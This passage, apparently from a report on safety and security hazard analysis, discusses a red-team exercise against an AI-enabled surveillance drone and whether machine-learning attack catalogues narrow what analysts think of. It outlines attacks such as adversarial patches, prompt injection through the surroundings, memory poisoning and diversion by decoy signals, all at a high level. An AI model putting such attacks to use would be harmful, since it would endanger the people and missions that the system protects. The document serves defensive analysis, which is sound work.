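Both teams listed the same four kinds of loss: injury or death, equipment, the mission and sensitive information. The defenders listed injury or death first, while the attackers listed sensitive information first. The teams also agreed on most hazards, but the defenders missed one, a drone becoming uncontrollable. Since this can happen without an attacker, a catalogue of attacks might not have helped them find it.

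The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which counted as relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least in part. Walsh and colleagues describe three in detail. All three lead to the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

- The attackers disguise themselves as friendly troops. This fails because the defenders use machine-readable tags to identify their own side.
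- The attackers wear adversarial patches, patterns designed to make the vision model overlook them. The defenders had considered special training for the model and processing of its input, but only a practical test could show whether these would work.
- The attackers create ambiguous signals elsewhere. The drone is designed to investigate such signals, so it leaves its route and misses the real intruders. The defenders had no safeguard, and the attack succeeds.

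Of the three, only the adversarial patch would be listed as a standard attack in a machine learning catalogue. The diversion does not require a model error, because the drone does what its designers intended at a moment when that is dangerous. STPA is meant to reveal this kind of problem.

#### How many of the attacks are in the catalogues

The slides list short titles for 20 of the 21 attacks. Walsh and colleagues do not match the attacks to catalogue entries, so the grouping below is a judgement based on the titles.

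| Group | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clear match with a catalogue entry | Prompt injection through the physical surroundings; poisoning a language model's memory with false positives; false alerts caused by images; adversarial patches | 4 |
| Possible match | Defeating a classifier that works by majority; flooding the computers or network | 2 |
| GPS, battery, alerts or operator workload, with no clear match | Blocking GPS; making GPS drift; draining the battery; overwhelming the operator with alerts; triggering investigations by two drones at once | 5 |
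| Other physical, sensor or tactical attacks | Disguise; ambiguous signals; very thin wires; loss of navigation; mirrors that mislead the laser sensor; sensor failures that trigger fail-safes; striking while sensors are degraded; radio jamming; collision with a building in bad weather | 9 |

Two of the four clear matches also concern alerts, so seven of the 20 attacks involve GPS, the battery, alerts or the operator's workload.

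Other people would classify some of these attacks differently. Overwhelming the operator resembles an ATLAS technique in which attackers flood a system with junk data to waste people's time, and a broad definition of evasion could include the disguise and the mirrors. Counting these three and the possible matches gives nine of the 20 attacks, so a team that worked only from machine learning catalogues would still have no prompt for the other 11. Some of those, such as radio jamming, belong in catalogues of attacks on ordinary networks and vehicles, which a drone team ought to consult anyway.

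This is good evidence that such catalogues are too small to define the scope of a study, but weak evidence that they narrow attention. The defenders used STPA-Sec and, as far as the slides show, no catalogue, yet they still failed to anticipate 11 attacks. A team can therefore overlook a great deal without a list to distract it. The slides also do not break down the unanticipated attacks by type, so they do not show whether a catalogue could have helped.

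It was one exercise on one system, and the slides do not give the size of the teams or the time they had. The results seem to rest largely on discussion, since Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that some defences need practical tests. Most importantly, the exercise did not compare teams doing the same task with and without a catalogue, which is the only way to detect narrowing.

#### Red teams that aim at the model

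Walsh and colleagues designed the exercise partly in response to research by Anusha Sinha, also of the Software Engineering Institute. According to the slides, Sinha found in 2025 that red teams for generative AI, which test a system's defences by playing the attacker, focus narrowly on the model and neglect the system around it.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), treats the testing of AI as a specialised form of an older practice, the red teaming of ordinary computer networks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), argues that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, and that its use on generative AI has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models.

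Catalogues may contribute to this. Red teams already use ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, and a team that starts from a list of attacks on models will naturally attack the model. But there are other explanations. A company that hires a red team may ask it to test only the model, and the testers may be machine learning researchers who know little about batteries or radio links.

The attackers in the drone exercise looked at the whole system, as their mirrors and wires show. Walsh and colleagues credit STPA-Sec for this. They may be right, but a drone has so many obvious physical weaknesses that a red team using only ATLAS might also have thought of attacking its battery.

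### Ways of ordering a session

Supporters of catalogues have several replies to the criticism that lists narrow attention. Most concern when the team sees the list or who sees it.

In an open pass, the team looks for hazards without a prompt list. For the insulin system, each person might spend ten minutes writing down causes of a wrong dose, and the team would then spend twenty minutes combining the notes. The team would consult the catalogue only after that, because a prompt such as "poisoning" could limit what people think of next but would not remove hazards already on the worksheet.

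Half an hour adds only about 7% to a HAZOP with four effect prompts, which takes a little over seven hours on the illustrative figures used earlier. If the leader marks each entry with the stage at which it arose, the team can also see later what the catalogue contributed.

None of the experiments described here tested whether people do better when they think freely before seeing a catalogue than when they see it at the start. The fixation studies give indirect support for thinking freely first, because some of them found that people who were not shown an example used fewer of its features.

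One group can work with the catalogue and another without it, and their lists can then be merged, so the catalogue cannot narrow the thinking of the group that has not seen it. Goromaru's experiment is the closest to a test of this approach. He merged the lists of six people who brainstormed and three who used guidewords, but did not compare the merged lists with those of a single group of nine.

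The drone exercise also had two separate groups, and the attackers contributed 11 attacks that the defenders had not anticipated. Both groups used forms of STPA-Sec, so the additional attacks probably came more from involving other people with a different aim than from any difference between the groups' lists.

If the four-person insulin team split into pairs, one pair would have to work without the pump engineer. Separate groups are more practical for a large project, or for a company that can ask its security staff to work through the catalogue on their own.

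The worksheet could end with an "other" row for causes that do not fit any prompt. Of the four replies, only this one has been directly tested in an experiment, and the result is discouraging. The fault trees had such a branch, and the instructions explained why it was there, but people still gave it far too little weight.

An "other" row in a worksheet might work somewhat better, because the team writes a cause in it instead of a percentage. But an empty row at the bottom of a long page will probably stay empty, so the leader could replace it with more specific questions, such as "What else could make the training records wrong?" and "What could go wrong here with no attacker?" This follows from the finding that a branch seems more important when people see it in pieces.

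A team can use the catalogue as a final check by completing its HAZOP or STPA first, then going through the catalogue for anything it missed. The security experts in Labunets's study described using their catalogues this way, but she did not assign anyone to open the catalogue only at the end, so her results don't show whether the timing mattered.

A final check protects the earlier work from fixation more completely than a short open pass does, but it can reveal gaps when there is little time to fix them. A team that discovers on the last afternoon that its diagram has no training store must add a node and repeat part of the study. With a deadline close, it may instead record the poisoning entry as "not applicable".

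To avoid this, the leader can read the catalogue alone beforehand and, without mentioning any attacks, check that the diagram includes the training store, the people who release new models and any text given to a language model. The team then has the better diagram from the beginning and hears the names of the attacks only at the end.

A direct test of these arrangements would need at least three sets of similar teams analysing the same system for the same total time. One set would have the catalogue from the start, one would get it only at the end, and one would never see it. The experimenters would count hazards both in and outside the catalogue. If the teams that started with the catalogue found fewer outside hazards than the teams without it, the list would have narrowed their search. Comparing both groups with the teams that saw it last would show how much of that loss the later timing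 prevents.
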